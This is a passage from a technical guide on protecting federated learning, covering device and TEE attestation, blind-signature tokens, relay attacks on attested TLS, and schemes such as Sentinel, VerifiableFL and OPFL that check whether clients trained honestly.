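With App Attest, an iPhone creates a key pair in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that never releases the private key. The app's server sends a random number so that an attacker can't reuse an old response. Apple then issues a certificate covering the new public key, the app's identity and the random number. The server checks the certificate and stores the public key. For later requests, the phone signs a hash of the data it is sending, along with a counter that must increase each time. A federation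 could include the model update in that data, which would tie the update to the phone's key.

Play Integrity provides verdicts instead of a lasting key. The app requests a token from Google and passes it to its own server, which uses it to check whether Google Play recognises the app and whether the app is running on a certified Android device. Android phones can also create keys in secure hardware and prove that the keys were created there with a chain of certificates that leads back to Google.

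These checks should exclude ordinary emulators, so an attacker would need real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed a price of roughly $25 per device. At that price, adding one fake client for every ten real ones would cost $2.5 billion in a federation of a billion phones, but $25,000 in a federation of 10,000. App attestation is therefore a much stronger defence for very large federations than for small ones.

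One phone can also get several identities, because reinstalling an app creates a new App Attest key. Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys a device has recently created for their app, so they can look for suspiciously high numbers.

Attestation can't establish that a phone's owner is honest. The owner can still poison the training data by typing false text into a genuine keyboard app. A phone with a compromised operating system may also pass attestation, and leaked hardware keys can make a fake device look real. The federation must accept Apple's and Google's decisions about which devices count as genuine. Excluding old phones and those running unofficial versions of Android may leave their owners' data out of the model.

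### Proving membership without a name

A permanent key for each phone makes Sybils easier to control, but it lets the server link all of that phone's contributions. If the server can read individual updates, its operator can combine what each one leaks about the same person. Even with secure aggregation, the operator could track over many months when a particular phone was idle and charging.

Anonymous tokens make it harder for the server to identify phones that have passed attestation. An issuer checks the phone's attestation, then uses a blind signature to sign a token without seeing it. The phone later gives the token to the server, which can verify the signature but cannot tell which phone received the token.

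In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. Suppose $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. All the arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 33.

1. The phone chooses a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by computing $7^7$, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
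3. The phone divides by its blinding number. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The phone gives the server 5 and 14. The server computes $14^3 = 2{,}744$, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the server saw 5 and 14. A different token with a different blinding number could also have produced the 7, so the two organisations cannot match one pair of numbers to the other even if they compare records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, includes tokens of this kind.

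The issuer can limit each phone to one token a day, and the server can accept each token only once. An attacker with one phone can then contribute only once a day, however many accounts they create.

Even with the tokens, a phone's network address may identify it, and so may the timing if it requests a token and spends it a second later. The issuer could also mark phones by using a different signing key for each one, so phones need a way to check that they are all getting the same key.

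A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It sends the proof with a number computed from its secret and the current round. If it submits twice in one round, the numbers match and the server rejects the duplicate. Its numbers in different rounds look unrelated. Tertulino and colleagues released code for such proofs but did not evaluate it. Their version uses a count of accepted submissions instead of the round.

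Anonymity makes some other defences harder. FoolsGold can't build a history for a client that the server doesn't recognise from one round to the next. If an anonymous phone sends a harmful update, the server can reject that update but can't ban the phone, and the issuer doesn't know which phone to refuse next time. Hospitals face less of this conflict because the members of a federation already know one another. They can sign in under their own names and use secure aggregation to hide what each contributes.

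## How does a trusted execution environment prove what it is running?

A certificate can tie a model update to one of the ten hospitals, but it can't show which program produced it. A hospital's administrators control its computers, so they could alter the agreed training code without any other member noticing. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are areas isolated by hardware, can help address this problem through remote attestation, a signed, hardware-backed statement of what code a machine has loaded.

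### Keeping the machine's owner out

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. In a cloud, so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In a TEE, the processor blocks outside software from reading or changing a protected area of memory, and it encrypts the area's contents before they leave the chip for the memory modules. The host's software never gets the encryption key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Researchers have broken these protections on real hardware, as a later section describes.

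TEEs differ mainly in how much software they put inside the protected area:

- A process enclave, such as Intel SGX, protects part of a single program and leaves the operating system outside. Programs usually need adapting, or a layer such as Gramine that supplies the operating-system functions they expect.
- A confidential virtual machine protects a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Existing training software can run in it unchanged.
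- Arm TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. It isolates the secure world's memory but does not necessarily encrypt it.
- A confidential GPU extends a confidential virtual machine to the graphics processor that does most of the training. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips offer this.

A small protected area contains less code that could have a flaw. Casella (2025) points out in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* that with SGX, only the enclave can reach the data, whereas with TDX, users must also trust the virtual machine's operating system, its other applications and its administrators. But small areas are harder to use for machine learning. Early enclaves had little protected memory and could not use GPUs. Casella cites PPFL, a 2021 system for TrustZone, which had to train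 a network one layer at a time to fit it into memory and took three times as long.

On a machine with a confidential GPU, data also need protection as they travel between chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after it, too, has passed attestation. For the hospitals' X-ray classifier, a confidential virtual machine with such a GPU is the most practical choice.

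### From a random challenge to a decision

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for remote attestation in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to admit the machine. An endorser, usually the chip's maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect. One organisation can fill several roles.

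A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The attester's hardware supplies the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code it loaded when the TEE started. Changing even one character of the code gives a completely different hash.
3. Software inside the TEE asks for a report. It can fill one short field itself, and it uses this field for the nonce, often hashed together with a public key that it has just created.
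4. The hardware, or a protected component that the maker supplies, signs the report with an attestation key that outside software cannot read.
5. The verifier follows the maker's certificates to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. It checks the nonce and looks up the measurement in a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the relying party admits the machine or sends it a secret, such as a decryption key.

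Write $H$ for the hash function, $AK$ for the attestation key, $pk$ for the new public key and $v$ for the version of the chip's security firmware. The report and its signature are then

$$m = H(\text{loaded code}), \qquad d = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, pk), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{AK}(m,\, v,\, d)$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The verifier accepts only if $\sigma$ is valid, $d$ contains its own nonce, $v$ is recent enough and $m$ is on the list. Including $pk$ allows the relying party to encrypt a secret that only the software in this TEE can read, provided the matching private key has stayed inside.

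The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a hospital could start the approved software once, save the signed report, switch to altered software and keep sending the old report. The nonce must come from outside the attester because otherwise the hospital could prepare reports in advance, as Sardar (2026) warns in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock of their own.

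### A hospital joins a confidential FLARE job

NVIDIA's FLARE framework has a confidential mode that puts the server and each client in a confidential virtual machine. *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes the design for version 2.7, which runs on an organisation's own AMD servers with NVIDIA GPUs. The design is mainly meant to stop sites from stealing the model, but its checks also control which training program a site can run.

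Suppose the largest of the ten hospitals wants to join. The steps below also draw on NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*.

1. The project administrator packages the reviewed training program and builds a virtual machine image for the hospital. The program goes on an encrypted system disk. The administrator gives the disk's key to a key broker, along with the measurement that the broker should expect.
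2. The hospital receives the encrypted disk, the firmware, a Linux kernel and a small startup filesystem. It also gets unencrypted disks for its settings, logs and patient data. It copies its 30,000 X-rays onto the data disk, or connects a network drive, and starts the machine.
3. The AMD processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and the startup filesystem, which contains a small program called InitApp.
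4. InitApp obtains a signed report and sends it to Trustee, an open-source service that includes both an attestation service and the key broker.
5. If the evidence is genuine and the measurement matches, the broker releases the disk key.
6. The virtual machine unlocks its system disk. A second attestation covers the GPU as well as the processor, and then the FLARE client starts and connects to the server with the certificate from its startup kit.
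7. The server and clients check each other's attestations. In NVIDIA's example settings they repeat the check every 120 seconds and stop the job if it fails.

In RFC 9334's terms, the hospital's virtual machine is the attester, Trustee's attestation service is the verifier, and the key broker is the relying party. The broker's sample policy denies every request unless the measurement in the verified evidence equals a single stored hash. It does not check the hospital's name or the contents of its data disk.

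A hospital administrator who wanted to change the training program, such as by removing a cap on the size of model updates, would first have to get past the encrypted disk. They could rewrite InitApp to reveal the disk key, but this would change the measurement, so the broker would never send the key. NVIDIA also uses an integrity check, dm-verity, to detect changes to disk partitions. The virtual machine has no remote login or console, and its firewall allows only listed connections. But the administrator could relabel the X-rays before starting the machine, and every attestation check would still pass.

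The operator must turn on an option called kernel-hashes. Without it, SEV-SNP measures only the firmware, and the hospital could replace the kernel and InitApp without changing the measurement. InitApp must also be inside the startup filesystem, because the processor would not measure it anywhere else.

The processor does not directly measure the training program, which is on the system disk. The disk key and the integrity checks link the program to the measurement, so that link depends on the person who built the image. NVIDIA states that its design assumes this person, the computer they used and the Trustee service are fully trustworthy. If the technology company that runs the hospitals' server also built the image on its own computer and ran the Trustee service, each hospital would be running that company's sealed program on its own patients' records. The hospitals would be safer if they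 reviewed the code, watched or repeated the build, and had someone they all trust run the key broker.

The startup kit is also on the unencrypted settings disk, so the hospital's staff can copy its private key and use it outside the virtual machine. A valid certificate alone therefore doesn't show that a message came from the attested program.

### What a valid report leaves open

If nobody has extracted the attestation key, a valid report proves that a TEE on genuine hardware started with code that has a particular measurement, and that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose its nonce. This is useful evidence against model poisoning by altered software, but it does not prove that the hospital is behaving properly.

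The maker's signature doesn't establish who owns the machine or where it is. An attacker can buy the same model of AMD server as the hospital, start the same image and get an equally valid report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. They recommend limiting trust to particular devices when physical possession matters, because someone who holds a machine can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot. A federation could do this with a list of its members' chips, but it would need a reliable way to compile the list.

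The report also doesn't show what happened after startup. If an intruder exploits a bug in the FLARE client an hour into training and takes control of it, the startup measurement stays the same, so repeating the attestation every 120 seconds would not reveal the intrusion. Frequent checks can still reveal that a machine has restarted with different software or can no longer produce valid evidence. Proving that the client carried out each training step correctly requires further evidence, which the next section covers.

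The measurement also identifies code without showing whether it is safe. A program with a serious bug still has a valid hash, and if the approved program leaks patient data, attestation only confirms that the hospital is running the leaky version. The more software a TEE contains, the harder that software is to review. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, asks providers to let customers attest everything they have to trust, and advises customers to adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs.

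### Valid evidence from the wrong machine

A party that receives attestation evidence over a network needs to know that the evidence came from the machine at the other end of the connection. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by combining attestation with an ordinary TLS connection. In Intel's RA-TLS, for example, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed RA-TLS and a proposed IETF standard and found that neither verifies the server's identity. An attacker who controls part of the network can therefore divert a connection to any machine that presents the right attestation evidence.

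Suppose a hospital connects to the federation's server, which runs in a TEE. An attacker redirects the connection to a different machine, whose attestation key they have extracted. They can use this key to sign a report containing the approved measurement, whatever the machine is really running. The hospital accepts the report and sends its model update to the attacker. The attack works even if the federation's real server is secure, because the attacker only needs the key from one compromised machine, which can be anywhere in the world.

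The hospital can close this gap by also requiring an ordinary certificate that the federation's root authority issued to the federation's server. The machine abroad lacks the matching private key, so it can't complete the connection.

Relay attacks are a separate problem, in which the evidence comes from the right machine but the attacker is at the other end of the hospital's connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied protocols that send evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. To tie the evidence to the connection, the server puts a value from the exchange in the report. They tested seven choices for this value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value computed from the client's opening message, the server's temporary public key, and three combinations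 of these. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found all seven insecure.

An attacker can defeat a nonce by relaying it. The hospital sends its nonce to the attacker, who forwards it to the real server and passes the server's genuine evidence, which contains that nonce, back to the hospital. Including the server's temporary public key in the evidence is better, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key. But if that private key leaks, the attacker can collect genuine evidence from the server and complete the hospital's handshake themselves.

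To rule out relays, a protocol has to satisfy a condition that the researchers write as

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

Binding evidence to a connection requires that if the client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the server produced $e$ on a connection with secret $y$, then $x = y$. The most important secret is the one that encrypts the data sent after the handshake. Both sides compute it from the handshake messages up to and including the server's last one, but the server sends its evidence before that last message. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake may never be able to provide this binding on its own.

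They propose attesting after the handshake instead. Each side derives a number from the finished connection's secrets, and the server includes this number in its report along with a fresh nonce. Suppose the hospital's connection to the attacker gives 1234, while the attacker's connection to the real server gives 5678. The server's report contains 5678, so the hospital rejects it. In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but a formal proof was still in progress.

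Relay attacks are more serious the more easily a private key can leak from a TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, argues that a robust protocol puts session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, in the report. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker would then need physical access to steal the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that these attacks work without physical access. Software inside a confidential virtual machine usually creates the TLS key, so a bug could expose it, and weak random numbers could make it guessable. They point out that some AMD Zen 5 processors could report success while returning values that were not random enough. Their threat model seems more realistic for a confidential virtual machine, because it contains a whole operating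 system that might have such a bug.

The relay flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and several developers have acted on the findings. One proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors. In September 2026, the company Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues considered products from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable that month.

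A federation therefore needs certificates to identify each hospital and attestation to check that the hospital isn't running altered code. With attestation alone, a stranger's server could join. Certificates are still needed when attestation follows the handshake, because an attacker with an extracted attestation key could sign the correct connection number.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) emphasises that checking both a certificate and attestation evidence is not enough if they belong to different machines. Someone with a copy of a hospital's startup kit might present the hospital's certificate from a laptop and relay evidence from the hospital's real virtual machine. One remedy is for the virtual machine to create the private key itself, so that the key is never on a disk that the hospital's staff can read, and to put the public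 key in its attestation report. The federation's root authority would issue the certificate only after checking that report.

### What the protection costs

Casella measured how much TDX slows federated learning in OpenFL, another open-source framework. One server and three clients, each on its own dual-processor machine, trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and MobileNetV3-Small (about 1.5 million), for 100 rounds. Casella compared the results with those of an earlier SGX study that used the same models and datasets. The table, calculated from the published times, shows how much longer training took than in an unprotected run on the same hardware.

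| Model and data | TDX | TDX and TLS | SGX | SGX and TLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 8% | 13% | 71% | 93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 23% | 79% | 93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 18% | 25% | 101% | 110% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MNIST | 43% | 47% | 63% | 73% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 | 18% | 25% | 47% | 60% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 24% | 75% | 97% |

TDX added less overhead in every case. Its largest slowdown was with MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST, which took 76 minutes instead of 53, or 43% longer. Casella suggests that the smaller model's design may suit the hardware less well, and that OpenFL adds overhead by sending models layer by layer, since this model has about three times as many layers as the larger one. Neither would explain why MNIST was so much slower than the other two datasets, so the 43% slowdown may partly reflect an unusual run.

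Most of SGX's slowdown on ResNet-18 came from Gramine rather than the enclave itself. Training on MNIST took 115 minutes without protection, 190 with Gramine alone, and 197 with both, so Gramine accounted for 75 of the 82 extra minutes. For MobileNetV3-Small, it accounted for between a third and a half of the extra time. The SGX machines also had older processors with fewer cores, so comparing percentages is fairer than comparing times, but still inexact.

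These tests used small images and ran on main processors instead of GPUs. For GPUs, the best measurements come from large language models outside federated learning. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection reduced training performance by 10% to 13%, entirely because of encrypting the traffic between GPUs. When running a finished model, it reduced performance by 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger penalty on an older chip, where two language models processed 11.5% to 20.2% less text in the same time.

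The way software sends work to the GPU explains much of this variation. Asad and Grunseid found that calculations ran at almost full speed, but that sending the GPU one operation took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 operations separately per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded all the operations in advance and sent them together, protection made each step 1.04 times as long.

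A hospital that trains its X-ray classifier on one GPU would not need to encrypt traffic between GPUs. But a small classifier can consist of many short operations, so training might slow down a lot if the software sends them to the GPU one by one. The hospitals should measure this on their own system before choosing hardware, especially since the server waits for all ten of them and one slow hospital would delay the rest.

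Casella's training times and the B200 figures don't show how long it takes to set up a confidential machine. NVIDIA's guide gives about 1,000 seconds to build each FLARE image, or roughly three hours for ten hospitals and a server if the administrator builds them one after another. Confidential virtual machines can also be slow to start. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federated-learning system for agriculture, reports that this delay became unimportant because its protected server ran for a long time.

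## Can a client prove that it trained honestly?

Suppose the largest of the ten hospitals passes attestation when it starts its machine, trains for 36 rounds and then uploads its update for round 37, which should result from 600 training steps on 30,000 X-rays. Attestation covers only what the machine loaded at startup. To show that it trained honestly in round 37, the hospital would also need to prove that it began with the right global model, ran every agreed step on its own data and sent the result unchanged.

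One early approach was to run the client's training program in an enclave, where the hospital's administrators can't interfere with it. OpenFL, the framework in Casella's speed tests, can do this with Intel SGX. If the isolation holds and the program has no exploitable bug, the code that started is still the code running in round 37. But Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that the server may check the attestation only when the connection opens, and that this check is hard to link to the finished model. If a hospital extracted the connection's encryption key from the enclave, it could send any update it liked, and the server would accept it as coming from the enclave.

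### Repeating part of the work

In 2020, Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed repeating part of the training inside a TEE on the client's machine, in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*. The TEE signs a report on whether the results match, so the server can detect skipped work and made-up gradients without a full repeat of the training.

How well this works depends on how much of the training is false. If a client falsifies $c$ of its $N$ steps and the TEE repeats $k$ steps chosen at random, the chance of catching the client is

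$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Suppose the TEE repeats 20 of the largest hospital's 600 steps. It is certain to detect cheating if the hospital skipped all of them, but the chance is about 88% if the hospital skipped 60 and about 3% if it falsified only one. The hospital must also commit to a record of every step before it learns which ones the TEE will repeat, because otherwise it could do only those steps honestly.

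Partial re-execution is better at catching free-riders than poisoners, because a free-rider must skip many steps to save much work, while a poisoner may need to tamper with only the last one.

*Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 13 systems, describes a 2024 variant that moves the TEE to the server. The server enclave repeats a sample of each client's training and runs the simpler operations on a GPU. Clients no longer need special hardware, but the enclave needs their data to repeat the training.

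### Recording the training as it happens

Sentinel is a system that monitors a client's training instead of repeating it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed it for small devices with Arm TrustZone. The training program runs in the processor's normal world, and a recorder runs in the secure world:

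1. Before the federation starts, its organiser adds monitoring code to the training program. This is called instrumentation.
2. At the start of each round, the server sends every client the global model and a fresh random challenge.
3. While the client trains, the recorder logs the program's control flow, meaning the order in which it jumps between instructions, calls functions and returns from them.
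4. The recorder also tracks critical variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset must stay read-only. The weights, gradients and loss may change, but only through the proper operations.
5. At the end of the round, the TEE signs a report, which the client sends with its update.
6. The server checks the signature and the challenge, compares the control flow with the expected path and looks for forbidden changes to the variables. It aggregates only the updates that pass.

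Write $CF$ for the control-flow record, $CV$ for the record of critical variables, $\delta$ for the update and $ch$ for the challenge. With the hash function $H$ and the TEE's signing key $sk$, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(CF,\ CV,\ \delta,\ ch)\big)$$

Including $\delta$ ties the record to one update, so a client can't train honestly and then send a different one. Including $ch$ prevents the client from reusing its report from round 36 in round 37.

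An honest training step loads a batch, computes the model's outputs, the loss and the gradients, then calls the optimiser to update the weights. If an attacker redirects the program to a malicious optimiser, the control flow no longer matches the expected path. If the attacker keeps to that path but overwrites the finished weights in memory, the record of critical variables contains a change the optimiser didn't make.

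Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested both attacks with 100 clients over 30 rounds, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the backdoor success rates for non-IID data, where each client held images from only half of the classes.

| Attack and data | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious optimiser, Fashion-MNIST | 18.4% | 55.0% | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
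| Malicious optimiser, CIFAR-10 | 38.5% | 44.0% | 99.9% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Replaced update, Fashion-MNIST | 70.5% | 80.0% | 99.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Replaced update, CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 69.0% | 99.9% | 26.5% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because both attacks break exactly the rules that Sentinel checks. The attackers neither tried to deceive the recorder nor corrupted the data before the program loaded it. Sentinel also had a record of how each client produced its update, while the robust aggregation rules used only the updates. The results still show how useful the extra information can be. With non-IID data, trimmed mean let more backdoors through than plain averaging in all four cases.

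I would put less weight on the paper's accuracy figures for untargeted attacks.

Some results for Krum are far higher than the accuracy the same models reached when Sentinel excluded every attacker, which suggests an error.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, monitoring slowed training by between 8.7% (for a text classifier) and 20% (for an image classifier). It increased memory use by less than 1%, and the server could check a report in 2 to 6 milliseconds. The reports grow with the amount of training. With the larger image model, they grew from 29 kilobytes for 64 images to 119 kilobytes for 256. At that rate, one pass through 30,000 X-rays would produce a report of about 14 megabytes.

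Sentinel is better suited to defending against a remote attacker who has broken into an honest owner's device than against a dishonest owner. Its guarantees depend on the TEE, the instrumentation and the privileged software that controls access to memory. A hospital's administrators normally control that software, so they might be able to tamper with the training without the record showing it.

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) uses attestation more loosely. Its system gives each client a trust score based on evidence such as its running processes, its open network ports, and hashes of its program and dataset. This evidence describes the state of the client's machine, but it doesn't show that a particular update came from a particular training run.

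### Signing every step

Guo, Paverd and colleagues designed VerifiableFL for settings where any participant, including the server's operator, may be dishonest. They assume that a dishonest participant may control all the software on their own machine and even read the memory of its TEE. They exclude only advanced physical attacks on the hardware.

Each step of a round runs in its own protected virtual machine. When a step finishes, the machine produces a signed record:

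$$r = \mathrm{Sign}_{AK}\big(H(\text{inputs}),\ H(\text{code}),\ H(\text{outputs})\big)$$

where $AK$ is the hardware's attestation key. For a training step, the inputs are the global model and the client's dataset, and the output is the local model.

The dataset appears in the record as a data commitment, a hash that fixes the data in advance without revealing them. To compute it, the client hashes each block of the disk, hashes the results in groups, and repeats until a single hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the virtual machine check each block when reading it. The client also mixes in a random value so nobody can confirm a guess about the data by hashing the guess.

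An auditor, such as another hospital or a regulator, then collects every participant's records. The auditor checks the signatures, compares the code hashes with a list of approved programs, and links two records whenever an output of one is an input of the other. The links form a graph from the finished model back to the datasets.

In this example, a federation of two hospitals, A and B, is in round 37. Each should train on its own data, add noise for differential privacy and send the resulting model to the server, which averages the two models. A does this, but B skips the training and runs the noise program directly on the global model, one of the free-riding strategies described earlier. The two-character codes below stand for hashes.

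| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Server finishes round 36 | d2 | 5c |
| A trains | 5c and A's data, a1 | 3e |
| A adds noise | 3e | 91 |
| B adds noise | 5c | 88 |
| Server averages | 91 and 88 | c4 |

All five signatures are valid, and all the code is on the approved list. Every model that a participant used in round 37 also matches an earlier output. B's cheating is visible only in the shape of the graph. Working backwards from c4, the auditor can trace A's contribution from 91 through a noise step to 3e, then through a training step to 5c. B's contribution goes from 88 straight to 5c, with no training step.

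Other kinds of cheating leave different traces:

- If B makes up an update with the hash 66, the server's record has 66 as an input, but no record has it as an output.
- If B edits the training program, its code hash is not on the approved list.
- If B relabels its X-rays between rounds, its data commitment changes.
- If B resubmits its result from round 36, a link skips a round.
- If the server's operator leaves out B's update, B's last record has no link to the average.

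A record proves only that the code produced the output from the inputs at least once. B could therefore run the training program many times with different random choices and submit the result it preferred, unless the federation fixed those choices in advance.

VerifiableFL makes cheating detectable but doesn't prevent it. If the auditor waits until training ends, a bad update will already have influenced the model, and a free-rider will already have received the model. The server could probably check each round's records before it averages the updates. In a test with artificial records, verifying the signatures and building the graph took 2 seconds for ten clients over 1,000 rounds, and 19 seconds for 100 clients.

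### The cost of the records

Guo, Paverd and colleagues built VerifiableFL on NVIDIA's FLARE and trained six models with four clients for ten rounds. The table shows how much lower training throughput was than on unprotected machines.

| Model | Confidential virtual machines only | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (language) | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 (language) | 4% | Under 10% |
| MobileBERT (finding disease names in text) | 4% | 5% |
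| BERT (finding disease names in text) | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 (images) | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet (images) | 7% | 11% |

The overhead was below 10% for every model except LeNet, which is so small that fixed overhead takes up a larger share of its training time. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took about 0.7 seconds. Running the steps in separate virtual machines adds more overhead, because the system has to package the model and send it between them.

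These measurements come from an emulation of the proposed hardware. The full design needs a change to AMD's firmware that lets a virtual machine request signatures without holding any secret, which is meant to protect the records even if the machine's memory leaks. Guo, Paverd and colleagues couldn't change the proprietary firmware, so they used a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a security chip and runs in a more privileged part of the same virtual machine. AMD's real security processor took less than 7 milliseconds to supply a report, so the speed estimates should carry over, but the prototype is less secure than the full design.

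Rizzini and colleagues surveyed 13 systems and judged that only VerifiableFL fully covers data use, training and aggregation. They note that no commercially available hardware yet supports VerifiableFL's full design.

### What the records do to poisoners and free-riders

Requiring a valid record for every training step largely limits a malicious client to poisoning its data rather than altering its model update directly. For example, no approved program would multiply the smallest hospital's update by 50, so the inflated update would have no matching record. The hospital could still corrupt its X-rays before committing to them, but that usually does less damage.

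Records could also make norm bounding work with secure aggregation. If the approved program limited the update's norm and then masked the update, and both steps produced records, the server could confirm without seeing the update that the client had applied the limit.

Cryptography can also enforce the limit. In ACORN, which Rizzini and colleagues surveyed, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its masked update is within the allowed range without revealing the update's values. On a laptop processor, a client needed about 4 seconds per round to produce the proof for a small digit classifier and 76 seconds for ResNet-20, a larger image classifier. But a client can easily make up numbers within the range, so the proof doesn't show that any training took place.

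Free-riders who return the global model, add noise to it or resubmit its last change would have no training record, so requiring one would remove their main way of saving computing power. A client that has no useful data, or doesn't want to use what it has, could still run the approved program on public or random images. The program could count the examples itself, so a client with 100 examples could no longer just claim to have 5,100, but it could still reach that count by supplying 51 copies of each.

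### Proof-of-learning

Some methods check training without trusting the client's hardware. In proof-of-learning, the client saves copies of the model during training, along with the information needed to repeat the steps between them. A verifier later repeats some of those steps and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. Guo, Paverd and colleagues object that such schemes either require too many resources or can be subverted.

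The method has two further problems in a federation. The verifier needs the client's private data, and repeating the training honestly may not give exactly the same result. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add numbers in different orders, and small differences can grow over many training steps. The verifier must therefore allow some tolerance, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

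Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, address both problems. A committee repeats the training using secure multi-party computation, a technique in which several computers work on data that none of them can read:

1. Before training, the committee compares honest training steps on a GPU with the same steps in the protected computation, and records how far the gradients differ.
2. Each client commits to its training data and pays a deposit.
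3. In every round, the client commits to its gradient and splits it into secret shares, one for each committee member.
4. The committee then picks some of the submissions at random, repeats those training steps and compares the gradients.
5. If the differences exceed the limits from step 1, the committee rejects the gradient and the client loses money from its deposit.

The limits apply to the whole distribution of differences, including the largest one, so an attacker can't hide a big change to one parameter among millions of normal values. In the tests, OPFL rejected no honest clients and stopped every attack, including one in which the attacker knew the limits and searched for a harmful gradient that would stay within them.

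Those tests assumed that the committee checked every submission, but the paper's main speed figures assume that it checks only 1%. With five clients training LeNet, checking 1% was about 99 times as fast as checking everything and 626 times as fast as a method based on zero-knowledge proofs. At that rate, a client that cheats in a single round has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while a free-rider who cheats in all 500 rounds has about a 0.7% chance ($0.99^{500}$).

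The deposit is supposed to make up for the low checking rate. If one undetected attack is worth $1,000 to a client, the deposit must exceed about $99,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the expected gain. A deposit that large may deter a hospital that wants to save on computing, but perhaps not an intruder who is risking the hospital's money.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A client could instead prove mathematically that its update came from the agreed training program and the data it had committed to. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or trusting a chip maker.

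Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a client claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

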